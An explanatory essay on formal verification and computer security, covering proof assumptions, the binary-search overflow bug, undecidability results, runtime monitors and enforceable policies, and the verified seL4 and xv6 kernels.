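# Formal verification and computer security: what can and cannot be proven about software on networked machines

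## What it means to prove something about a program

Formal verification is the use of mathematical logic to prove that a computer program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The idea is nearly as old as programming. Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) traces it to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. For most of the time since, verification was too slow for ordinary software. Jon Bentley complained in *Programming pearls*, his magazine column of the 1980s, that automated verification was still little more than talk. Lim, Tu and colleagues estimate in *Pre-QED* (2026) that verifying seL4, one small operating-system core, took about twenty person-years.

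AI has sharply reduced the cost of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. More everyday software will probably be labeled "formally verified", and users who want to rely on that label need to know what the proof covers.

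### The parts of a verification result

A running program is a physical process in a chip, and nobody can prove a theorem directly about a physical process. Verifiers therefore write a mathematical model of the program, the machine and whatever surrounds them. They write the specification in the same mathematical language, along with any further assumptions, such as a maximum input length. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the model and assumptions to the specification. A proof checker, a small program at the core of systems such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, accepts the proof only if every step follows.

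A proof about a program always shows that if the assumptions hold, the program as modelled meets its specification. More work on the proof does not remove the "if". Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain in *BP* that a proof is a deduction about a model, while "this system is secure" is a claim about the world, which only observation can support. An attack on a verified system does not disprove the theorem, but it shows that the model or the assumptions did not match the system. An evaluator who trusts the proof can still skip most of the code and spend the time on the assumptions.

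The theorem statement needs the same scrutiny, because a proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is worth having. In an example from *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), researchers gave an AI translation tool a deliberately false piece of algebra: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) In translating this into formal language, the tool added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became a provable theorem. *SoK* (2026), a review of verification tools for cryptographic software, accordingly lists theorem statements among the things a user has to trust.

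### How one proof covers every input

Binary search is the standard classroom example. The program looks for a number, the key, in a list that is already in ascending order. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats. With the positions in the list numbered from 0 to n − 1:

```
lo = 0
hi = n - 1
while lo <= hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2        (rounded down)
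    if a[mid] < key:           lo = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:      hi = mid - 1
    else:                      return mid
return "not found"
```

Testing this program on every possible input is infeasible, because there are about 6 × 10^89 different sorted lists of just ten 32-bit numbers. A proof can cover every input because it applies to an arbitrary list and assumes only a precondition, a statement that must be true before the program starts. Here the precondition is that the list is in ascending order. The postcondition, which must be true when the program ends, is that any returned position holds the key, and that the program returns "not found" only if the key is nowhere in the list.

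A loop can run any number of times, so the proof also needs a statement that is true before every pass. This is the loop invariant. For binary search it is: *if the key is in the list at all, it is at a position from lo to hi, and no position in that range is outside the list.*

- At the start the range is the whole list, so the invariant holds.
- During a pass, mid lies between lo and hi, so the program reads an entry that exists. If that entry is smaller than the key, then so is everything before it, because the list is in order. The key can only be further right, and moving lo to mid + 1 loses nothing. The argument for moving hi is the mirror image. If the entry equals the key, the program returns the right position.
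- If the loop runs out, lo has passed hi and the range is empty. By the invariant the key is not in the list, so "not found" is correct.
- The range gets at least one position shorter on every pass, so the loop must end.

The argument holds for a list of any length, whatever numbers it contains, so a page of reasoning can cover more cases than any computer could run.

### The same program on 32-bit numbers

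The argument still has a gap, at the words "mid lies between lo and hi". This is true of mathematical integers, which have no largest member, but many programs store an integer in 32 bits, which can hold only values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647.

Suppose the search has to cover positions lo = 1,500,000,000 to hi = 1,600,000,000 of a very long list. The midpoint should be 1,550,000,000, but lo + hi is 3,100,000,000, which does not fit in a 32-bit signed integer. In Java, for instance, the sum wraps round by 2^32 to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, so the program tries to read an entry at a negative position. A search that starts from position 0 can overflow on its second pass. If the list has two billion entries and the key is in the upper half, that pass adds 1,000,000,000 to 1,999,999,999.

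Programmers published and used this code for years. Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006) describes how he learned that the version in Bentley's book *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had proved correct and tested, contained the fault. The book had been out for about two decades. Bloch had put the same fault into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The fault appears only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which hardly anyone could have stored in the 1980s. Bloch concluded that programmers must test programs as well as prove them correct. That seems right, but Bentley had done both, and no test he could have run on the machines of the day would have caught the fault.

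In fairness to Bentley, an exercise in *Programming Pearls* calls the proof unfinished by some standards and asks how the reader would rule out run-time errors such as "word overflow". And Hoare (1969) had already listed three things a machine might do when a sum is too large. Each of them breaks binary search in its own way:

- If the machine stops at the overflow, the search never returns an answer.
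- If it substitutes the largest number it can hold, the midpoint comes out as 1,073,741,823, which is to the left of lo. The search will normally step backwards and then repeat that step for ever.
- If it wraps round, as Java does, the position is negative.

So "binary search is correct" is incomplete as a claim until we specify the arithmetic. One repair is to keep the code and add the precondition that the list has at most 2^30 entries. Then lo + hi is at most 2^31 − 2, so the sum fits and the old proof holds. The other repair is to change the line to mid = lo + (hi − lo)/2, which in the example gives 1,500,000,000 + 50,000,000 and never produces a number larger than hi. Bloch also offered a C version, which he corrected in 2008 after a reader pointed out that it relied on a sum whose result the C standard leaves undefined.

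Current tools make this mistake hard to overlook. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that treats every arithmetic operation as a step that may fail. Its worked example is a function that computes the remainder of x divided by 3,329, using multiplication because division is slow. The theorem is that if x is below 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns the right remainder. Lean accepts the proof only if it shows that the multiplications do not overflow and the subtraction does not go below zero. For Bentley's midpoint, the same tool would have required the user to prove that lo + hi fits in 32 bits, which is impossible without a limit on the length of the list.

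### What has to work besides the program

A program relies on more than arithmetic. A user program, such as a browser or a music player, runs on top of a kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart from one another. The user program gets memory, files and network access through the kernel. Programmers write both kernels and user programs as source code, which a compiler translates into the instructions the processor carries out. A faulty compiler can therefore produce faulty instructions even if a theorem about the source code is true.

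The trusted computing base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) traces the term to the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating computer systems. Ho and colleagues list theirs: the Rust compiler, two translation tools, the Lean checker, hand-written descriptions of certain processor instructions, the formal version of each cryptographic standard, and the good behaviour of any code that calls theirs.

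Verifiers can shorten such a list by proving the theorem about the compiled instructions, which removes the compiler from it but requires a detailed model of the machine. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a program on the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. The theorem has reasonable limits that a reader would not guess from the headline. It assumes one specific processor, a kernel that does not refuse the program's requests for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash while starting up, before its main part begins.

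### How much a theorem can claim

Verified programs differ widely in what has been proved about them. The weakest common claim is that the program never crashes. Memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use, is a separate property because an illegal read often causes no crash. In Java, which checks every array position, the faulty binary search stops with an error, so it crashes but remains memory-safe. In C, it may read whatever is at the wrong address and continue.

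Anthropic's theorem about the 123 libraries covers both, because the team compiled the code so that illegal memory accesses turn into crashes. According to Lim and colleagues, the theorem is that the program ends normally for every input under 64 megabytes. The "program" here is a library together with a fuzz harness, a short test routine that feeds it data. (Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether it fails.) Lim and colleagues built an example to show how much depends on the harness. Their small library hands out data in chunks, and the harness opens a data source, reads once and closes it. The proof succeeds, but it covers only that way of using the library. If another program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

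Functional correctness is the stronger claim that the program does what its specification requires on every permitted input. A search that always returned "not found" would never crash or access forbidden memory, but it would be useless, and the postcondition above rules it out. Ho and colleagues used 237,000 lines of Lean to prove functional correctness for 16,700 lines of Microsoft's cryptographic code.

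A security property concerns what other people can do to a system or learn from it, and functional correctness does not guarantee it. Code can compute exactly the right result yet take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, and an attacker with a precise clock can exploit the difference. Ho and colleagues' theorem does not cover such leaks, which are known as side channels. Security properties can be proven, but they must be stated separately. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report a machine-checked proof of the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) proves that the small kernel xv6 does not crash, but leaves open whether programs keep making progress or can leak data to one another.

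Any security property also needs an attacker model, a list of what the attacker can see and do. Sometimes this list is only implicit. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof that one program on an ARM processor cannot leak information to another. The processor model used in the proof contains registers, memory and little else, and it has no clock. The theorem therefore assumes that the attacker cannot measure time, but readers have to infer this from the model, which is about 7,000 lines long.

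### Verified, tested, certified, secure

People use *tested* and *verified* almost interchangeably, but the words refer to different kinds of evidence. *Tested* means that someone ran the program on particular inputs and checked the results. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a test supports a claim that something exists, while a proof supports a claim about all cases. A failing test is therefore very good evidence of a bug, which anyone can reproduce, but a thousand passing tests are evidence about only those thousand inputs. *Verified* here means that a proof covers every input the assumptions allow. Keles wants people to stop saying "verified software" and instead name the properties they verified. This is good advice, given how much the theorems above differ.

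*Certified* usually means that an authority checked a product against a published standard and approved it. The evidence may be paperwork, tests, inspections or, at the most demanding levels, a proof, so the word means little unless the reader knows which standard was used.

*Secure* is the hardest of the four to define. Murray and van Oorschot offer three meanings: the system withstands the attacks actually made on it over some period, it withstands every possible attack, or it withstands every attack open to an adversary with stated powers. Proofs can address only the third, but the public tends to take the word in the second sense. In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explained in its own FAQ that its proofs do not guarantee this.

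## Which properties can be decided, proved or enforced

Computer scientists proved decades ago that no program can correctly decide whether any given program is safe. A common objection is that this theorem makes formal verification impossible, but it only limits tools that must judge every possible program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. Two other limits on security claims have little to do with this theorem. A single run of a program cannot reveal every kind of violation, and a monitor that stops a misbehaving program cannot enforce every kind of policy.

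### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some program answers it correctly, in finite time, in every case. The halting problem asks whether a given program p, run on a given input x, ever stops. To see that this is undecidable, suppose that someone has written a program H that takes any p and x and always returns the right answer, "stops" or "runs for ever". Then anyone could write another program, D, that uses H:

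```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) = "stops":   loop for ever
    else:                   stop
```

D takes the text of a program p, uses H to find out what p does when given that text as input, and then does the opposite. The next step is to run D on its own text.

- If H returns "stops" for D, then D loops for ever, and H was wrong.
- If H returns "runs for ever", then D stops, and H was wrong again.

So no correct H exists. Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects many of these attributions and examines whether they are accurate.

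Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to almost any question about what a program computes. It states that all non-trivial semantic properties of programs are undecidable (Böhme, 2024, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*). A property is semantic if any two programs with the same results on every input either both have it or both lack it, where running forever counts as a result. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and a programming language that can express any computation.

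The proof turns a decider for such a property into a decider for halting. One example is the property "returns 0 on every input". To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, we can write a program q that ignores its own input, runs p on x and then returns 0. q has the property if p stops on x, and otherwise runs forever and lacks it. A decider for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other semantic properties, with a different last step in q.

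The theorem does not cover every question about a program. Some of the questions it leaves out are decidable, such as whether the program's text contains a certain instruction, or whether the program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input, which anyone can check by running it. Strictly, the theorem does not cover memory safety either, because two programs can return the same results while only one of them reads forbidden memory. Memory safety is still undecidable, by almost the same proof. In this version, q simulates p on x without touching forbidden memory, and makes one illegal read if the simulation halts.

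Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, applied this reasoning to viruses, programs that infect other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of themselves. Suppose a detector examines any program's text and always gives the right verdict. Cohen sketched a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other programs if the verdict is "not a virus", and infects nothing otherwise. Either verdict is wrong, so no such detector can exist. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other tasks in malware analysis, such as detecting code that misbehaves only when something triggers it. Whether a permission can ever reach the wrong user is also undecidable in general.

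Cohen expected defenders to accept some false alarms and some misses in return for catching most viruses. His example virus starts with the line 1234567, so a few lines of code can stop it by refusing to run any file that starts that way. An attacker who knows about this check can change the line to 123456. Cohen also noticed that a compiler meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, so even a perfect detector of viruses, in his sense, would flag some legitimate software.

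### What undecidability leaves open

A question that is undecidable in general can be easy to answer for a particular program. Binary search always halts because its range shrinks on every pass. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries settle the same question for much larger programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points on a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system.

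An automatic analyser is *sound* if every program it passes has the property being checked, and *complete* if it passes every program that has the property. If the property is undecidable, no analyser can be sound, complete and certain to finish, but designers can give up any one of the three and still have a useful tool.

Most sound analysers reject some safe programs. Suppose x lies between −5 and 5, and a program reads entry x·x of a list whose positions run from 0 to 25. The read is always legal, but an analyser that tracks only the range of each variable will multiply x's range by itself, get −25 to 25, and report a possible illegal read. The programmer can then rewrite the line, add a check or prove by hand that the read is safe. Other tools return "don't know", or keep searching for a proof until the user stops them. Tools that give up soundness report only flaws they have actually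 found and miss others. Böhme warns that false alarms can also harm security, since a developer who gets too many may overlook the real flaw.

In any proof system that proves only true statements, some programs that never crash cannot be proved crash-free. If every such program had a proof, a tool could run a given program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, while also going through all possible proofs in order of length. It would eventually find either a crash or a proof, which would settle whether the program can crash. This is impossible, because no tool can decide that for every program. An example for Lean is a program that goes through all possible Lean proofs and crashes if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If Lean's logic is consistent, this program never crashes, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Lean cannot prove that.

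Few people write such programs to get work done. A programmer usually has some reason to think the code is safe, and a formal proof makes that reason explicit. Böhme lists Rice's theorem among nine challenges that, he argues, force us to assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system. The theorem gives that conclusion little support, because developers can choose to write a program they are able to prove safe. His other challenges, such as false assumptions and properties nobody thought to require, seem much more serious. He acknowledges that theoretical limits have never stopped practical progress.

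### Finite machines and solvers

Another reply to the halting argument is that real computers are finite. Halting is decidable on a finite machine, though the reply gives no practical method for deciding it. A machine that gets no further input and returns to an earlier state will repeat itself for ever, so one can run it until it either stops or has taken more steps than it has states. But one gibibyte of memory holds 2^33 bits and so has 2^(2^33) possible states, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. The step counter alone would need another gibibyte. Even 34 bytes of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80).

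Practical tools avoid checking states one by one. Many translate the question into a logical formula and pass it to a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. For the midpoint in binary search, the formula has one variable for each bit of lo and hi, and it is true when 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi and lo + hi does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. A solution is an input that triggers the fault, for example lo = hi = 1,073,741,824. For the repaired midpoint, lo + (hi − lo)/2, the corresponding formula has no solution, which proves that no pair of positions causes an overflow. Trying every pair would require checking up to 2^64 combinations. A typical solver tries a value for one variable, derives the consequences, and, when it reaches a contradiction, records the combination that caused it so that it never tries that combination again.

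Loops are harder to check because a formula has a fixed length, while the number of passes through a loop can vary without limit. *Bounded checking* copies out the loop body a set number of times, say 20, and checks all inputs for runs of up to 20 passes, so it misses a fault that first occurs on pass 21. For binary search with 32-bit positions, 31 copies are enough, because halving the range leaves nothing to search after 31 passes. A web server that handles requests for months has no such limit, so the analyst needs a loop invariant or must assume a maximum number of passes, which an attacker may be able to exceed.

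Some formulas take solvers a very long time. Theorists study the worst case through 3-SAT, where a formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each joining at most three variables or their negations with "or". Exhaustive search over n variables takes up to 2^n attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) cites a 1985 algorithm that cuts this to about 1.618^n, or roughly 10^21 instead of 10^30 for 100 variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that such improvements have a limit: for some constant c above zero, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

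In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that, for every c above zero, solves formulas with n variables in less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough. In OpenAI's version the exponent is at most a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. Leaving out the constant and taking logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.75 for a formula with 2^64 variables.

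The refutation does not improve today's verification tools. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its best algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The refutation matters for theory because researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a group of k mutually connected points in a large network. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that those problems may still be hard, but that ETH can no longer be used to argue this. The new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, and P versus NP remains open. The halting problem, Rice's theorem and Cohen's argument never depended on ETH.

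### Safety, liveness and noninterference

The properties themselves also differ in kind. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a run of a system as a *trace*, an infinite sequence of states in which a run that ends repeats its last state for ever. A *trace property* P is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies P if all its traces are in P. Two kinds of trace property are basic:

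- P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols, for every trace t ∉ P there is a step i such that t[..i]u ∉ P for every u, where t[..i] is the trace up to step i and u is any continuation.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that is in P.

"The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a safety property, because once the write has happened, nothing later can undo it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because at any moment the answer may still come. An answer satisfies this property however late it arrives, so users usually want a deadline. Requiring the answer within five seconds makes it a safety property.

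Every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and each kind has its own method of proof. The prover finds an invariant for safety and, for liveness, a quantity that shrinks as the program runs but cannot shrink forever. In the proof of binary search, the loop invariant showed that the search never returns a wrong answer, and the shrinking range showed that it eventually returns an answer.

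Confidentiality does not fit this scheme. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *noninterference* in 1982 for systems in which some users have high clearance and others low. It requires that removing all the high users' commands changes nothing that the low users observe. Clarkson and Schneider write this, for a deterministic system with a set of traces T, as a condition on pairs of runs:

for every t in T there is a t′ in T such that t′ contains no high inputs, and low users provide and observe exactly the same things in t and t′.

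Suppose Alice (high) and Bob (low) share a printer that tells each user their place in the queue, and nobody is supposed to learn whether Alice is printing. The queue starts empty, and Bob sends one document.

| | Alice | Bob sees |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | sends nothing | "You are number 1" |
| Run 2 | sends a document just before Bob | "You are number 2" |

Bob can tell from the number whether Alice is printing, but this leak shows only when the two runs are compared. A badly made printer that always told Bob "You are number 2" could produce Run 2 without leaking anything. Run 2 can therefore occur on both secure and insecure systems, so no test that checks runs one at a time can show that a system violates noninterference.

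Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word *hyperproperty* for requirements of this type. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, where each system is a set of traces. A limit on average response time over all runs is another example, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

Removing some of a system's possible runs can violate a hyperproperty but not a trace property, which each run satisfies on its own. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system meets the policy that possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a programmer implements the free choice by always outputting the secret, the new system does only what the old one was allowed to do, yet it leaks the secret every time.

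Verifiers can still prove noninterference, as they have for the seL4 kernel. *A temporal logic of security* (2013) cites one technique, *self-composition*, in which the verifier puts two copies of the program side by side, gives them the same low inputs but different high inputs, and proves that their low outputs never differ. This is an ordinary safety property of the combined program, so existing tools can handle it. But Clarkson and Schneider point out that one well-known definition of noninterference is designed to ignore whether a run ends. A program that hangs whenever a secret bit is 1 can therefore satisfy that definition.

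### What a monitor can enforce

Many systems rely on monitoring programs while they run instead of proving anything about them in advance. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe the steps of a single run and stop the program when it is about to break the policy. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems are of this type. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

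- The monitor observes one run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. This excludes noninterference.
- The monitor cannot know the future, and the program might stop at any moment. So it cannot let a forbidden beginning through in the hope that later steps will put things right.
- The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. The steps up to that point are the finite beginning in the definition of a safety property.

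A monitor can enforce "no network message after reading a file" by remembering only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program when it next tries to send a message. This prevents the program from sending out what it has read, but it also blocks harmless messages. Monitors that guard against leaks generally enforce a safety property stricter than the policy people want. The rule also has to cover every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep inside the program.

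In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller. A monitor can then block everything the seller does except delivering the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who does nothing has taken no forbidden step.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. One example is "Nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource." A monitor cannot enforce this by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. If the policy counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. Basin et al. (2012) added this distinction to the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and determined exactly which policies are enforceable in that setting.

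A monitor can enforce more properties if it can also hold back a program's actions and carry them out later. Such a monitor could hold the customer's payment until the goods arrive, so that no payment goes through without a delivery. This rule goes beyond safety, because a payment waiting for its delivery breaks it only if the delivery never comes. The monitor still cannot make the seller deliver. It also cannot detect the printer's leak from Bob's run alone, but someone with the printer's code can compare both runs before anyone prints.

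## Proofs of whole operating-system kernels

Most monitors run inside a kernel or depend on one, so a fault in the kernel can defeat them all. Testing finds only some of these faults, because a kernel's behavior depends on the exact order in which programs and devices act. But some kernels are small enough to prove correct. The best known is seL4. Its designers kept it simple so that they could verify it, and the first proof appeared in 2009. In 2026 two researchers at MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, and changed little except to fix the bugs they found.

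### seL4: from specification to C

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does as little as possible. It shares out memory and processor time and passes messages between programs, and it leaves file systems, networking and nearly all device drivers to ordinary programs. A program can use an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a *capability*, a token that grants stated rights to that object.

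Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, used Isabelle to verify the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel, which differ in detail. The scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, is a good example:

- The *abstract specification* covers what each operation does. Its scheduler picks any program that is ready to run, or lets the processor idle.
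- The *executable specification* covers how the kernel does it. Its scheduler keeps a queue for each priority level and searches the queues from the highest priority down.
- The C code does the same search with pointers and fixed-size machine words.

A lower description *refines* a higher one if everything the lower one can do is something the higher one allows. To prove this, the verifier defines a relation R that links states of the two descriptions, for example a set of ready programs in one and a chain of pointers in the other. The main step is then to show the following:

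if R(σ, s) holds and the lower kernel can move from s to s′, then the higher kernel can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the two kernels start in related states, their states stay related after every step. The C scheduler meets this condition because it picks the first ready program it finds, and the abstract scheduler may pick any ready program. The verifier also has to prove that the queues agree with the kernel's other records of which programs are ready. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants of this kind. In the step from the abstract to the executable specification, proving the invariants took about 80% of the effort.

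Between kernel operations, the model lets user programs make any change to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. As long as the assumptions hold, therefore, no program can crash the kernel or subvert it with a malformed request, and every request eventually returns.

A kernel proven to match its specification has the same bugs as its specification. Klein and colleagues concede this, but point out that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and much easier to reason about. At 4,900 lines, it is still too long for a reader to see at a glance that it isolates programs from one another.

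### Integrity and confidentiality

Later work therefore proved security properties of the specification and showed that they also hold for the code. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three: integrity (an application cannot modify data without authorisation), availability (it cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources) and confidentiality (it cannot learn information from other applications without authorisation).

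Each theorem holds only if the system is set up in certain ways. Integrity fails if the designer gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory. Confidentiality is guaranteed between "domains", groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, but not between programs in the same domain.

The confidentiality theorem uses *intransitive* noninterference, which allows programs to influence each other only through authorised channels. For example, a program with secret files may be allowed to send them only to an encryption program, which may send its output to the network. Plain noninterference would forbid this arrangement because the secret files affect what reaches the network.

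Confidentiality did not follow from the 2009 theorem, because a C scheduler that used a secret to choose between two ready programs would still refine the specification. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team worked, announced a separate confidentiality theorem for the C code, then 8,830 lines long. The theorem required that devices not access memory directly, that the kernel not deliver device interrupts to programs, and that nobody change the channels between partitions while the system ran. NICTA called such restrictions common in high-assurance systems, but they would constrain a designer who wants to use an ordinary network card.

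### From C to machine code

In 2009 the team had to trust the compiler, GCC, which is much larger than seL4 and whose developers may interpret the C standard differently from the verifiers. Heiser (2026) describes in *seL4* how the project removed this assumption. A separate set of tools proves that the machine code GCC produced behaves as the C code does in the correctness proof. This proof covers one compiled kernel, and it holds even if GCC miscompiles other programs.

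The tools rely partly on automatic solvers. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that two of these give less assurance than Isabelle, but that the combination is still very strong. The method also works only for some processors and compiler settings.

### What seL4 still assumes

The same page lists the remaining assumptions:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
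- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as modelled, and the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, including the one that holds recent translations of memory addresses.
- The verifiers found all the conditions under which the kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. Isabelle checked the proofs of these conditions, but it could not check that the list was complete.
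- Devices capable of direct memory access (DMA), which read and write memory without going through the processor, are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality only, the model contains every channel through which information can leak.

The last assumption is false because the model leaves out timing, as the seL4 Foundation acknowledges. The others deserve attention too, because the Foundation has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. It reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009.

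### The cost, and which versions have which proofs

The 2009 proof of seL4 took about twenty person-years. Klein and colleagues attribute nine of these to general tools and libraries and eleven to seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel, including a prototype in the language Haskell, took only 2.2 person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Klein and colleagues thought they could verify a second, similar kernel in six person-years.

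Student projects and a port to another processor had revealed 16 defects before the C verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of C compared the value with zero. Even mistakes like these could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

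The effort needed to change the kernel varied widely. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Adding a single-use capability for replying to a message affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines.

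Each proof applies to a particular version of the kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two announcements, Heiser's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) and the Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. A dash means none of these pages lists a finished proof.

| Version | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
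|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with support for virtual machines | yes | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit x86 (most PCs and servers) | yes | – | – |

The 64-bit Arm entry is the newest. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that he expected the confidentiality proof by mid-year, and the company Proofcraft has since finished it. Barry (2026) explains that one difficulty was that this version lets programs use floating-point arithmetic and virtual processors, whose data can stay in the processor's registers when the kernel switches to another program. The proof has to show that the next program cannot learn anything from that data.

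Even small differences in configuration affect what has been proven about seL4. A second 32-bit Arm board, with floating-point support, has only the first of the three proofs. The x86 proof leaves out the fast path, an optimised route for common messages, and on RISC-V the proof of that route is still in progress. All these proofs are for a single processor core. seL4 also runs on several cores, but without a finished proof. Heiser expects the proof of a version with stronger real-time features in 2027. A manufacturer who advertises a product as "built on the verified kernel seL4" should therefore also name the configuration.

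### xv6: reasoning about the compiled bytes

xv6 is smaller than seL4 in lines of code, but does more of what people expect from an operating system. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly contain a file system, a disk driver and the usual Unix operations for starting and connecting programs. It runs on several cores at once, and device interrupts can arrive while the kernel itself is working. M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich describe its verification in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*.

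The theorem covers the bytes of the compiled xv6 kernel, 8,725 instructions in all, and the bytes of the initial disk. The proof therefore doesn't assume that the compiler is correct, but it has to account for the code the compiler produced. At one point xv6 divides by 360, the size in bytes of one of its records. GCC's code avoids the slow division instruction by shifting the number right three places, which divides it by 8, and then multiplying by 0x4fa4fa4fa4fa4fa5, the 64-bit number whose product with 45 is 1 more than a multiple of 2^64. The result is correct only for multiples of 360, and the proof shows that the number is always such a multiple.

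Kaashoek and Zeldovich modelled the processor using the formal description adopted by RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard. They added models of shared memory, serial ports, a disk controller, an interrupt controller and the power supply. The modelled machine has eight cores, and one core can take a step while another is partway through an instruction. The power can fail between any two steps. A failure erases everything in memory, and the machine restarts with a fresh copy of the kernel and whatever was on the disk.

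Nobody could check all the possible orders of events one by one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich use *concurrent separation logic*, which keeps track of who owns each piece of memory. Suppose that two cores both add 1 to a shared counter. The addition takes three instructions: load the counter, add 1, store the result. If both cores load 5 before either stores, both will store 6, and one addition is lost. Kernels prevent this with a *lock*, which only one core can hold at a time. The logic expresses the idea as follows:

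1. An instruction may access the counter only if the proof about that core owns it, and no two cores can own it at once.
2. While the lock is free, the lock owns the counter.
3. A core that acquires the lock gets the counter, and must give it back to release the lock.

While the core holds the lock, the prover can therefore reason about the three instructions as if no other core existed. A final theorem, proved once for the whole system, turns this reasoning into a plain statement about every execution of the modelled machine. The theorem requires a proof that all the invariants hold when the machine starts, which is impossible if any of them contradict each other.

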